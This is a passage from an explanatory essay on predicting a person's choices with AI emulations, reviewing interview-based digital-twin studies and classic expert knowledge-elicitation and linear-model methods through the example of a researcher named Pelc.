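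In the games, participants made choices such as how much of $5 to share with a stranger. The interview did not help predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with both. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. No participant had said in the interview how they would play, and the model found a basis for a guess in only 5.5% of cases. What people say about their lives may reveal little about how they make decisions that test their values.

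The most accurate simulations came from fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download, on other participants' interviews, survey records and answers to the test questions. It scored 75.2%, against 69.0% without this training. With demographics in place of the interviews and surveys, the trained model scored only 62.2%, so the training was of little use without detailed information about each person. This looks better than the earlier results in which fine-tuning weakened the personal signal, but it depends on hundreds of other people having answered each question.

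A simpler statistical model, which used each person's other survey answers, needed 200 participants' answers to a question to reach 69.8% accuracy, about the level of the interview simulation. With 50 it reached only 60.9%. Pelc's specialty may not contain 200 people who would fill in a questionnaire. An interview reaches similar accuracy without other people's answers, at least for members of the public.

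### Finding answers and inferring them

Sometimes the model can look up the answer in the interview, which Park and colleagues call direct retrieval. For example, a participant who says that poor health keeps them from working has answered a survey question about employment, even though Isabella had asked about health. In other cases the model has to infer the answer. Someone who mentions being at school full time probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

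To see how common each case was, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and label all 150 survey questions for each. Participants had stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions, and had stated or implied it for 41.4%. These are one model's judgments, and it is the same model that made the predictions, but they fit the pattern in the accuracy scores:

- For facts and behaviour, participants had stated or implied 70% of the answers.
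- For self-descriptions, the figure was 72%.
- For political attitudes it was 26%, and for social and moral attitudes 24%. Participants had stated only 1% or 2% of these outright.

Some of the inferences were nearly certain and others were loose. One participant said that they usually vote in every election, so they almost certainly voted in 2016. Another called themselves very liberal on almost everything, and the model used this to predict their view of the death penalty. An emulation has to rely on loose inferences for most topics the interview didn't cover, and the model is most likely to substitute the typical view of a group when it makes them.

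The interview simulation was still 5 points more accurate than the demographic one on questions whose answers participants had neither stated nor clearly implied, so retrieval and inference don't explain its whole advantage. The researchers don't know what explains the rest. Perhaps many small clues add up, each too weak to count as an implication.

Simpler methods couldn't reproduce what the model does with a transcript. The researchers also converted each transcript into a list of numbers representing its content and trained a standard classifier on them. It got 61.6% right, no better than the same classifier with demographics, which suggests that an interview is useful only to a system that can read it.

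### Removing most of the transcript

Two further tests suggest that much less material might be enough. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the remaining fifth kept 74% of the interview's accuracy advantage over demographics. When they replaced the transcript with a bulleted summary, accuracy was 68.7%, which kept 91% of the advantage.

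The summary result suggests that most of the benefit came from what people said, and little from how they said it. Good notes on an interview with Pelc might therefore be nearly as useful as the recording for predicting her answers. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether her emulation would still sound like her or reproduce her reasoning.

For the 80% result, the researchers deleted question-and-answer pairs at random and kept the rest in order. With about 180 exchanges per interview, some 36 would remain, scattered across topics from childhood to debts. By the script's time limits, an interview that stopped after 24 minutes would have covered the person's life story, turning points, family and friends, and would just have started on their neighbourhood. It wouldn't have reached the question about political views, which comes at around 39 minutes. The result therefore doesn't show that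 24 minutes of interviewing is almost as good as two hours.

Follow-up questions also carry information about the deleted answers that prompted them. In one published excerpt, a participant says that their childhood wasn't great, and Isabella sympathises with them about it before asking the next question. The transcript would still contain that fact if the earlier exchange were removed. People also repeat themselves over two hours, so a random fifth of the transcript contains more than a fifth of the information.

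A planned 24-minute interview could still do better than the random fifth, because the interviewer could choose the most revealing questions, but nobody in this study sat for one. The test shows that a broad interview contains a lot of redundancy for predicting broad survey answers. It doesn't isolate the adaptive follow-ups, so it doesn't show how much they contributed. Most of Isabella's follow-ups were requests for more detail, because the model was instructed to complete the answer to the scripted question. Asking Pelc what would change her mind about a compute limit is a different sort of follow-up, and this study has no evidence on how well it works.

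### Interview and test cover the same ground

Isabella's interview and the survey both covered work, religion, politics and money. An obvious objection to the experiment is that the model may have been mostly repeating what people had just told it.

Park and colleagues guarded against the simplest version of this problem, in which the interview and the survey ask for the same thing. They formed all 54,694 pairs of a survey question and an interview question and had a language model flag any that overlapped in this way. They checked the flags themselves, and a separate person coded 500 pairs to look for misses. They dropped 27 survey questions, most of them about plain facts such as education, race or whether the participant's mother had worked. With those questions left in, the interview simulation would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

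In an older analysis with GPT-4o, the researchers removed the 30 questions whose answers were most often in the transcripts. The interview simulation still led the demographic one by 9.5 points, measured as a percentage of retest consistency. After they removed another 30 whose answers the model could most often infer, the lead was 8 points. Party and ideology can't account for the difference, because the demographic simulation had both.

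So the model was doing more than reading answers back, but the interview and the task still overlap in subject matter. Screening for duplicate questions leaves many closely related ones, and the model draws its inferences from those. The paper accepts that, as a result, an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth doing for a task about exercise and fitness.

For Pelc, then, the choice of topics matters at least as much as the number of hours. The American Voices script would get her to talk about her parents, her rent and her health, which would probably do little to improve her emulation's answer on compute limits. To work as well for her as the script did for the public, an interview would have to cover AI research as widely as the script covers American life, so that most questions people later ask the emulation are close to something she has said.

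## Why interviews about a person can miss how they decide

An interview can cover the right subject and still leave a model unable to predict what someone would choose. Suppose an interviewer asks Pelc how she runs her research, and she says she is cautious and hates to claim more than she has shown. Later, a user asks her emulation whether to abandon a project after six months of unclear results. Her caution doesn't settle the question, because a cautious researcher might stop early to avoid wasting the grant, or carry on to avoid losing a finding that one more experiment could confirm.

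Caution is a *trait*, a general tendency that shows up in many situations. The emulation needs Pelc's *decision policy*, the rule she uses to make a choice from the details of a situation, which she may never have put into words. For example, she might drop a project after two attempts to alter part of a network fail to produce the effect she predicted, unless a student's thesis depends on it. Two equally cautious researchers can follow different rules, and an interview about what they are like may not reveal either rule.

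### A one-hour interview and 25 dilemmas

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested whether an interview about a person helps a model predict their decisions. The 46 participants each spent about an hour typing answers to a language model that interviewed them. It asked ten open questions on fixed psychological topics, including fears, blind spots, value conflicts and how the person makes decisions. It then asked three to five follow-up questions about whatever seemed unclear, inconsistent, emotional or characteristic, and finally summarized the person.

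Afterwards, the participants answered 25 dilemmas set in everyday scenes, which traded one value against another and had no correct answer. One was about a friend who keeps cancelling plans, and another was about a suspect without enough evidence against them. Most dilemmas offered three or four courses of action. GPT-5 then predicted each person's answers from different parts of the interview.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy (%) |
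|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2 |
| The ten main questions and answers | 39.5 |
| The whole transcript, with adaptive follow-ups | 40.0 |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8 |
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7 |

Using the whole transcript improved on the no-person baseline by 0.8 points (95% confidence interval −2.4 to +4.1) but did slightly worse than the majority baseline. People who had written more were no easier to predict. A second model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, scored 35.7% with the same transcripts, clearly below the majority baseline.

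One researcher, also a participant, gave the dilemmas to an AI assistant with months of memory of their conversations. It got 38.8% right, while a model that knew nothing about this person got 50.0% and a model given the interview transcript happened to do very well, at 62.8%. This is only one person, and the assistant had already been exposed to the study's materials. Still, the result counts against the idea that a large enough amount of someone's text will eventually contain their decision policies.

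Nobody answered the dilemmas a second time, so these scores can't be compared with participants' retest consistency. However, ten of the questions formed five pairs, each posing the same trade-off in two different scenarios, such as whether to follow a rule or get the better outcome. Participants took the same side in both versions only 32.6% of the time, about as often as random answers would match with three or four possible stances per pair. The different scenarios may have given people good reasons to change sides, but many of them may also have had no settled policy that an interview could have revealed.

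### Where the information went missing

To find out whether the transcripts lacked the necessary information or GPT-5 failed to use it, Su and colleagues audited the 453 wrong predictions that it made from whole transcripts on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. The auditor was another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the transcript, the person's real answer, the prediction and GPT-5's stated reasons. For each error it worked through these steps:

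1. It looked for a passage that would make a careful reader expect one option more than another. A passage that supported the wrong prediction as strongly as the real answer didn't count. If it found none, it labelled the error an elicitation gap, meaning that the interview had not drawn out the information. This covered 85.0% of errors.
2. If there was such a passage, it checked whether GPT-5 had quoted it. If not, the model had failed to retrieve it (3.8%).
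3. It then checked whether GPT-5 had relied on one fragment and missed a value or constraint that emerged only from several answers together (4.4%).
4. In the remaining cases, GPT-5 had quoted a suitable passage and drawn the wrong conclusion (6.8%).

In 60% of elicitation gaps, the auditor found something related to the dilemma, usually a general disposition that didn't settle it. For example, someone may say they value loyalty, which could be a reason to forgive a friend who keeps cancelling or to feel let down by them.

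An auditor who knew the right answers found useful evidence behind 63% of a sample of correct predictions, against 15% of the wrong ones. Someone who knows the right answer can easily read it into a transcript, so Su and colleagues ran a blind audit. Claude saw only the transcript and the questions, and recorded whether any passage favoured an option for each of the 782 combinations of a person and a multiple-choice dilemma.

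The blind auditor found relevant evidence in 52% of them. This is compatible with the 85% figure because a passage counted as evidence here even if it favoured an option the person didn't choose. Most of the evidence was weak, and in only nine of the 782 cases had the person said something explicit about the kind of situation in the dilemma. Where there was evidence, it favoured the person's choice in 35% of cases, while the majority answer was right in 48% of the same cases. Evidence also made almost no difference to GPT-5, which got 43.1% right with it and 41.0% without.

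The comparison between 35% and 48% puts the transcripts at a slight disadvantage, because the blind auditor was told to ignore what most people would do, and GPT-5 was told to use only the interview and no outside common sense. The study therefore doesn't show how well a model would do using both the transcript and knowledge of what most people choose.

A more serious weakness is that no human checked the auditors' labels. A program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, and a second model, from OpenAI, repeated both audits. It agreed with 91% of the labels from the first audit and attributed even more of the errors, 90.5%, to elicitation gaps. But two models can make the same mistakes. Neither audit can distinguish a policy the interview missed from a choice made without a policy, because the transcript would look the same in both cases.

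In a few cases GPT-5 had suitable evidence but reasoned badly, and these may point to a problem for emulations. It tended to follow rules, avoid conflict and honour every obligation, while the participants cut a friend off or let something go. If Pelc would reject a weak proposal from a close colleague, her emulation may be too polite to do so, even when given her policy.

### What the transcripts did contain

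The same interviews did help GPT-5 guess personality. Participants had reported their Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 in a popular personality scheme, or two types if they were unsure. GPT-5 also made two guesses per person. It included a correct type for 32.6% of people when it saw only the ten main answers, and for 54.3% when it also saw the adaptive follow-ups. Adding the follow-ups turned wrong guesses into right ones for fourteen people and did the reverse for four.

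Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit traits but not decision policies. Their evidence supports the claim about decisions better than the claim about traits. Myers-Briggs types are coarse, 46 people is a small sample, and the follow-ups barely improved predictions of the Big Five traits, which psychologists take more seriously. However, Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews did improve predictions of Big Five scores and self-descriptions, which is separate evidence that interviews reveal traits.

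One way to capture a person's decisions might be to describe how they make them. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, tried a version of this with 100 people from the Twin-2K-500 data set. A model turned each person's survey answers into three profiles. The first covered their background and beliefs. The second described how they make decisions, including how much they enjoy thinking, how they handle uncertainty and whether they hold out for the best option. The third covered what they value, including their attitudes to risk, saving and spending.

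Adding the values profile to the background and decision procedure raised accuracy by 1.4 points with one small model and 1.2 with another. Adding the decision procedure to the background and values made no statistically significant difference. A description like "analytical, and slow to commit" gives another trait but not the conditions under which someone commits. Almost all of the values profile's benefit came from questions about buying products at various prices, and the profile was based partly on similar information, the person's earlier answers about what they would pay. Nobody in this study had given an interview, and a profile based on someone's account of real decisions might do better.

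### Testing an interview on something it hadn't discussed

In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the interview and the test on the same subject, but the test used material that the interview hadn't mentioned. They asked homeowners open questions about replacing windows and doors, and about one company that replaces them. The whole session took about 30 minutes, including questionnaires and the test. In the adaptive version, 139 people spoke with an AI interviewer that had a list of things to find out and asked follow-up questions. The other 154 people recorded one spoken answer to each of a fixed set of questions on the same themes.

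Everyone then saw two of the company's mail advertisements and two of its television commercials, and rated each from 1 to 5 on five statements. They also ranked two sets of three claims about windows. A small Gemini model predicted their responses, first from demographic details alone and then with the interview and questionnaires about shopping habits added.

| Interview | Ratings, demographics | Ratings, with interview | Rankings, demographics | Rankings, with interview |
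|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.726 | 0.742 | 0.260 | 0.344 |
| Adaptive | 0.731 | 0.743 | 0.314 | 0.345 |

For ratings, a score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.743 means the model missed by about one point on the five-point scale. The interview and questionnaires reduced the average miss by only about a twentieth of a point. For rankings, scores run from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). A score of 0.345 means the model put about two thirds of the pairs of claims in the right order, compared with half for random guessing.

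The gains were statistically clear for the fixed interviews. For the adaptive ones, the ratings gain was borderline and the rankings gain could have been chance. With GPT-5-mini in place of Gemini, ratings and rankings improved significantly for both kinds of interview. The added material also helped the model tell people apart. On the 12 rating questions where this could be measured, agreement about who gave higher ratings than whom rose from about 0.03 to 0.20. Deng and colleagues found a real but modest benefit over demographics, though part of it may have come from the shopping questionnaires. They didn't report how well the average answer would have predicted people's responses.

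To find the source of the errors, the researchers had a model read each person's explanation of their response and score, from 0 to 4, how much of it the model could trace to the interview. Each additional point was associated with an increase in accuracy of 0.029 on ratings and 0.117 on rankings. Predictions were therefore less accurate when people judged the material on grounds the interview hadn't covered. These are correlations between scores that a small model assigned, but they fit the results of the dilemma study.

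The model could also draw the wrong conclusion from relevant facts. One participant had told the interviewer that their old window frames had rotted. The model predicted that they would care most about a claim that the windows would last 30 years, since someone at their stage of life would want windows that last. The participant, who was 72, explained that another 30 years hardly mattered to them and that they wanted fewer draughts now. Both lines of reasoning fit the information the model had, and only the participant could say which was right.

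Deng and colleagues then gave the model the person's response to one similar item, such as their ratings and comments on one commercial when predicting their response to the other. For participants with adaptive interviews, accuracy on ratings rose from 0.743 to 0.787, more than three times the interviews' gain over demographics in that group. The score for rankings rose from about 0.35 to 0.37, but this difference may be due to chance.

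The difference between those two results matters for an emulation. One set of ratings shows whether somebody generally marks high or low, which helps predict their other ratings. Ranking three claims removes this tendency, because one claim has to come first and another last however harshly the person marks. To predict a ranking, the model needs person-by-item signal, the part of a person's answer that is specific to the question. One neighbouring answer supplied little of it. For example, Pelc's score for one grant proposal would show that she is a harsh marker, but her emulation would still have to guess which of the next three she would fund.

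### Adaptive and fixed questions

Neither study found that following up on what people said, rather than asking fixed questions, improved predictions of what they would choose. So if the information needed to predict someone's choices isn't in the transcript, follow-up questions may not supply it.

Deng and colleagues compared adaptive interviews with fixed ones that had no follow-up questions, a setup that should have favored the adaptive interviews. People in the adaptive interviews spoke 952 words on average, compared with 609 in the fixed ones, and covered more themes in three of the four parts, but the final scores were almost identical.

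For a closer comparison, Su and colleagues gave 26 of their participants four fixed follow-up questions as well as the adaptive ones. The fixed questions covered, for example, a time when money or other people's expectations had forced a compromise, and a principle the person usually follows and an occasion when they broke it. GPT-5 scored 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones. The true difference could plausibly lie between 2.8 points in favour of the fixed questions and 4.2 in favour of the adaptive ones. Participants gave somewhat shorter answers to the fixed questions and answered them after the dilemmas, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

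Adaptive questions brought out more about people, but the extra material didn't bear on the decisions in the test. Deng and colleagues could extract about 112 distinct customer needs from 24 adaptive interviews, compared with 76 from 24 fixed ones. Among the 26 people who answered both kinds of follow-up, GPT-5 identified the right Myers-Briggs type for 65% with the adaptive questions and 46% with the fixed ones.

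This is probably because neither interviewer was trying to find out what would sway a particular choice. One had instructions to understand the participant as completely as possible, and the other to learn how people shop for windows. The two studies show that a follow-up isn't useful merely because it responds to the last answer, but they don't show whether follow-ups aimed at a particular decision would do better.

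### Why large gains on a survey are still possible

The two-hour interviews in the Park study raised accuracy by nine points over demographics. This seems to conflict with the findings above, but the studies differ in several ways.

| | Park and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,052 | 46 | 293 |
| Interview | Two hours on life and society | One hour on character and values | A few minutes of answers on windows and doors |
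| Test | 150 survey questions | 25 dilemmas | Reactions to advertisements and claims |
| Baselines | Demographics, majority | No information, majority | Demographics |
| Retest | Yes | No | No |

The most important difference is in the test questions. Most of the gain in the Park study came from questions that asked for facts or self-descriptions, and the dilemmas include none of these. They are closer to the economic games, where the interview didn't help either, and a few are adapted from such games.

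Coverage differs in the same way. Park's participants had stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during the interview, while explicit statements bore on only about 1% of the dilemmas. On political and social attitudes, where Park's participants had also said almost nothing explicit, the interview added four or five points over demographics. A benefit of that size might not show up with 46 people, since the confidence interval for the dilemmas extends to 4.1 points. The two sets of results on opinions are therefore closer to each other than the headline figures are.

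The choice of baseline explains less. Park's interviews beat the majority answer by about ten points, so their advantage doesn't depend on a weak baseline. The baseline in the dilemma study wasn't especially hard to beat either, because people disagreed so much that the most common answer was right only 40.7% of the time. It's impossible to tell how much the baseline mattered in the marketing study, because the only one it used was demographics, and average answers have beaten digital twins on similar tasks.

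GPT-5 is older than Claude Opus 5.5, the model behind Park's current results. A newer model might extract more from the dilemma study's transcripts, but Claude Opus 5.5 found little in them when it served as the blind auditor.

None of these participants were answering as researchers. Most of those given the dilemmas were in their twenties, and the situations were invented ones they may never have faced. Pelc decides every year which projects to drop and sees what happens afterwards, so she has had more opportunity to form stable policies than someone meeting a moral puzzle for the first time. An interviewer may therefore have more to find, but this is an inference that nobody has tested on researchers.

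### What a targeted question has to do

A targeted interview on a silent topic has to do more than mention it. The homeowners' answers about windows made only a modest difference to predictions about window advertisements, though the interviews were short, with people speaking for an average of four minutes in the fixed ones and eight in the adaptive ones. If an interviewer asks Pelc what she looks for in a grant proposal, she will talk about rigour and originality. Most of her colleagues would say the same, and two competing proposals may have both, so her answer may not help predict which one she would choose.

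The answer to a useful question would lead a reader to expect one choice over another, so the question should resemble the decision a user will later ask about, with the same kind of options and the same scarce resource. If Pelc has money for one project, does she pay for a replication in a large model or a new method that has worked only in a small one? Her choice is evidence about her policy, but the fact that would reverse it is better evidence because it shows where the policy switches from one option to the other. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios like this, but warn that their own fixed questions about past compromises were a step in this direction and didn't help, so the scenarios would have to be closer to the target decisions. Interviewers who work with experts have long used concrete cases for similar reasons.

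Pelc may also have no policy yet on a topic she hasn't discussed. If she has never thought about compute limits, she may make up a view on the spot and hold a different one next week. Asking her about the same trade-off in two forms, some time apart, would show whether her answer depends on the wording. If it does, the corpus should record that she is undecided, so that the emulation doesn't present a passing thought as her settled opinion.

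The interviewer can use a blind audit to check for gaps before the researcher leaves. Someone who doesn't know the researcher's views reads the transcript with a list of questions that users are likely to ask, and marks which answer the transcript supports for each one and on what evidence. If the only evidence for an answer is that the researcher seems cautious, the interviewer still needs to ask her about that question.

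## Drawing judgments from experts with cases and comparisons

Engineers faced the problem of unstated decision policies long before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s they built *expert systems*, programs meant to solve problems as well as a human specialist by applying a large store of rules. A medical system might contain the rule that a patient with a fever and a low white blood cell count has a certain class of bacterial infection. The engineers seldom knew any medicine, so they had to get the rules from doctors, who often couldn't state them.

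*Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt's practical guide to the interviewing methods that came out of this work, describes two causes. Experts repeat some decisions until they no longer notice how they make them, and then tell the interviewer that the answer is obvious or a hunch. They also justify their decisions in any way they can, so an expert may make a good decision but give the interviewer a false account of how they reached it. If Pelc says she rejected a proposal because its statistics were weak, she may have thought of the statistics only after rejecting it.

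According to Shadbolt, academics talk readily about their subject and have it well organised in their heads, but they may feel obliged to present a consistent story and may be remote from everyday problem solving. Practitioners think in terms of cases and may have little theory to offer. Pelc can explain as an academic what makes good interpretability research, but she acts as a practitioner when she has to choose which of three applicants gets her one grant. Emulating her requires knowing what she does when she has to choose, and most of the methods for finding out present the expert with particular cases.

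### Asking when a rule fails

The structured interview is the closest of these methods to an ordinary conversation. In Shadbolt's version:

1. The expert spends about ten minutes outlining a task, including the possible outcomes, what the choice depends on, and the main rules that connect the two.
2. The interviewer takes each rule in turn and asks when it applies and when it doesn't.
3. The interviewer repeats the second step until the expert has nothing to add.

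The interviewer keeps to a short list of questions. Asking why the expert would do something turns a remark into a rule, and asking what they would do if some condition were false produces a rule for that case. Asking for an unusual case reveals rare exceptions.

An interviewer could learn Pelc's rule for dropping projects this way. She says that she stops after two failed attempts. When the interviewer asks whether that is always so, she mentions an exception for a student's thesis. The interviewer then asks what she would do if the student had enough other material for a thesis, and she says she would stop. Her emulation now has a rule, an exception, and a limit on the exception. But Pelc can only report what she can put into words, and because the expert makes up the scenarios in this kind of interview, she may think only of ones that suit her rule.

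### Going back over a real decision

The *critical decision method* starts from something that happened. *Critical Decision Method*, a page on Gary Klein's website, traces it to a project with fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. As Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) explain in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, it extends an older technique for studying critical incidents by adding questions about what experts notice and how they tell situations apart. Shadbolt puts a typical session at about two hours:

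1. The expert chooses an incident in which their own decisions mattered, preferably not a routine one, and tells the story.
2. The interviewer goes back through it with the expert to build a timeline and mark each point where the expert made a decision.
3. They go through it again in more depth. At each decision the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what information they used, which other options they considered and why they rejected them.
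4. On the last pass, the interviewer changes the facts and asks what the expert would have done then, or what mistake a novice would have made.

Pelc might choose a project she ended last April. She first says she stopped because the results were unclear. The timeline shows that in March she had already refused to pay for another large run. When the interviewer asks about March, Pelc adds that another group had just failed to reproduce the finding her project relied on. The interviewer then asks what she would have done without that failure, and she says she would have paid for the run. Unclear results alone would not have stopped her, contrary to what her first account implied.

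This gives us a real choice and the fact that would have reversed it, which the interviews about people's character did not. It still relies on memory. Shadbolt has seen experts with heavy workloads merge several incidents into one and become confused when the interviewer asks for a timeline. Pelc's emails could show what happened in March, but what she would have done if the facts had been different remains her own prediction.

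### Comparing and sorting

Other methods give the expert an unfamiliar task. Hoffman notes in *Eliciting knowledge from experts* that such contrived tasks can reveal the expert's reasoning even if the interviewer doesn't ask about it.

The *repertory grid* comes from the psychologist George Kelly, who devised it in the 1950s to find out the terms in which a person sees other people. It works equally well with grant proposals:

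1. The interviewer shows Pelc three proposals and asks which two are alike, and how they differ from the third. She says that A and C could prove her wrong, while B will look like a success whatever happens.
2. That contrast becomes a scale from 1 to 5, and she rates all the proposals on it.
3. The interviewer repeats this with other sets of three until she stops producing new contrasts.
4. Finally, she rates how willing she would be to fund each proposal, and the interviewer looks for the scales that follow those ratings most closely.

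| Scale | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could prove her wrong (1) to could not (5) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| One person could do it (1) to needs a team (5) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Would gladly fund (1) to would refuse (5) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The first row differs from the funding row by a total of 3 points and the second by 9, so the risk of being wrong seems to matter more to Pelc than the size of the team. Five proposals are too few to rule out coincidence. But she came up with the contrast herself, and might never have mentioned it if asked for her funding criteria.

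In *card sorting*, the expert sorts cards, each with one item on it, into piles and names the piles. The expert then re-sorts the cards on a different principle, and repeats this until they can't think of another. In Shadbolt's example, a geologist sorted 18 kinds of rock seven times, by grain size, colour, density and so on. The piles can be turned into rules for telling the rocks apart, but dunite, lherzolite and peridotite were grouped together all seven times, so the geologist must use another distinction that the sorts didn't reveal.

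An interviewer can use the same check with Pelc. The cards would name 20 projects from her field, some she would have funded and some she would not. If a project from each group lands in the same pile in every sort, she hasn't yet revealed why she prefers one to the other, and the interviewer can ask her about that pair. Shadbolt warns that experts sometimes change the meaning of a category halfway through or leave out important qualifications, and advises recording what they say while they sort.

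### How much each method brings out

A group at Nottingham University ran most of the experiments that compare these methods. In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990) tested the structured interview, card sorting, laddering and protocol analysis. In laddering, the expert and the interviewer map the subject together as the interviewer asks for examples, alternatives and key differences. In protocol analysis, the expert is recorded reasoning aloud, and the transcript is then analysed. The experiment used eight experts on Stone Age flints and eight on pottery, and did not test the repertory grid.

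*The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) reviews the design. Each expert was interviewed or thought aloud (protocol analysis), and then did either a card sort or laddering. The researchers rewrote everything as if-then rules and measured efficiency as the number of conditions in the rules per minute spent on the session and the rewriting. Protocol analysis was the least efficient, although it captured knowledge that was hard to get in other ways. Sorting and laddering did well and tended to bring out different knowledge from the other two methods, which is an argument for using one method from each pair with Pelc.

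The researcher's own preference would be a poor guide to which technique to use. Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, used three methods to elicit knowledge about lighting for industrial inspection. Shadbolt concludes from that work that an expert's opinion of a technique doesn't indicate its real value. Experts often feel they are doing badly at a card sort when it is yielding as much as an interview.

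The efficiency scores need adjusting for an emulation because they include the time people spent turning unstructured talk into rules. A language model can read the transcript as it is, so protocol analysis might take less time now. Counting rules also measures only knowledge that is good enough for the job. As Shadbolt and colleagues point out, it doesn't test whether the rules model how that expert thinks.

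An earlier experiment in the series suggests how much experts leave out. It used 32 geology students because their teachers could supply a complete account of what the task required. Together the students covered most of it, but each covered only around 30%. They rarely misidentified anything while thinking aloud, so they must have known much more than they said. A repeat with 32 geography students gave broadly similar results. The participants were not seasoned experts, and they were naming things that have a correct name, so the figure may not apply to researchers. If it is even roughly right for them, though, Pelc could talk fluently for an hour and leave out most of what she uses to decide. The builders of an expert system could fill such gaps by interviewing more people, but adding her colleagues' rules to Pelc's emulation would make it more like them.

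Burton and colleagues also put people who knew nothing about a subject through the same procedures, and these novices produced plausible sets of rules from common sense alone. A language model has read far more than they had, and could write a convincing list of Pelc's funding rules without any information about her. There would be no reason to believe the list until it had predicted her actual choices.

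### Working out the policy from the choices

Experts can make decisions they can't explain, so another approach is to infer their policy from many of their decisions.

1. Pelc rates 100 grant proposals from 0 to 100.
2. Someone describes each proposal by the same few features. Here $c$ is 1 if it plans to alter part of a network and check the predicted effect, and 0 if not; $l$ is 1 if it includes a large model; and $k$ is its cost in thousands of dollars.
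3. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce her ratings, for example:

$$\text{rating} = 30 + 25c + 15l - 0.1k$$

4. The formula predicts her rating of a proposal she hasn't seen. One that plans the alteration, leaves out large models and costs \$200,000 gets 30 + 25 − 20 = 35.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether such a formula could judge better than the person it came from. He took ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had used 861 patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire to judge how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed the patients. He fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses, then compared the ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses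 at 0.28, and the typical formula's predictions at 0.31. The result held when he fitted the formulas to a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

Tiredness and boredom add noise to people's ratings, while a formula always gives the same answer. But a formula also loses any real insight that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg derived the balance between the two:

$$r_m - r_a = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

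Here $r_m$ is the formula's accuracy, $r_a$ is the person's accuracy, and $R_s$ is how well the formula reproduces the person's ratings. $R_e$ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the truth, and $G$ is how closely the person's formula agrees with that best one. $C$ measures insight that no weighted sum can capture. For the typical psychologist, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or 0.07, and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or a little under 0.05, so the formula has a small advantage.

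The formula predicts better than the person when the person's departures from it are mostly noise, and worse when enough of them are insight. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings, much of the noise cancelled out, and the average (0.35) did slightly better than its own formula (0.33).

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected similar results from other fields and found only one published exception. In that study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for their formulas. When Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial figures and reanalysed the data, 72% of the formulas beat their officers.

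Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did.

### A better judge can be a worse likeness

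These formulas succeeded at predicting diagnoses and bankruptcies, but an emulation has to predict the expert's judgments. Goldberg's equation shows the difference. If a formula reproduced Pelc's ratings perfectly, $R_s$ would be 1, both terms would be zero, and the formula would be exactly as accurate as she is, so a formula can be more accurate than Pelc only where it disagrees with her.

Some of that disagreement is welcome, because a formula that leaves out the noise in Pelc's ratings, such as the effect of tiredness, may be closer to her settled view than any single rating. But the formula also leaves out her exceptions. If she ignores cost whenever a student's thesis is at stake, a weighted sum slightly lowers the weight on cost for every proposal instead, unless someone knew to include the exception as a feature. Her interviews could reveal which exceptions to add.

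Dawes gives a more extreme example from the psychology department at the University of Oregon, which wanted to predict which of its graduate students the faculty would rate highly. The admissions committee's judgments correlated with the later ratings at 0.19, though he could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.48. But the formula contains nothing about any member of the committee, so two professors who disagreed completely about the importance of grades would get the same formula.

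Fitted weights do carry information about the person, and some evidence suggests they carry a lot. Goldberg notes that in ten years of research on many common clinical decisions, simple formulas had predicted a judge's responses about as well as the judge's own reliability allowed. The digital twins of survey respondents did not come close to the respondents' retest consistency. In Goldberg's own study, the typical formula correlated at 0.77 with the ratings it came from. But psychologists who share a training will agree on many cases, so part of that 0.77 probably reflects the profession's policy rather than the individual's. A fair test for Pelc would therefore use her deviations from her colleagues' average ratings.

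The method also needs many similar decisions. According to Dawes, fitted weights may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per feature before they predict new cases better than equal weights. With five features, that is 75 to 100 proposals. Pelc might have reviewed that many over several years, and a language model could score each one on the features. She will have made far fewer decisions about whether to change field or support a compute limit, too few to fit a formula.

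### What language models have tried with experts

Language models can take over asking the questions, and they can infer a policy from examples without anyone having to choose the features first.

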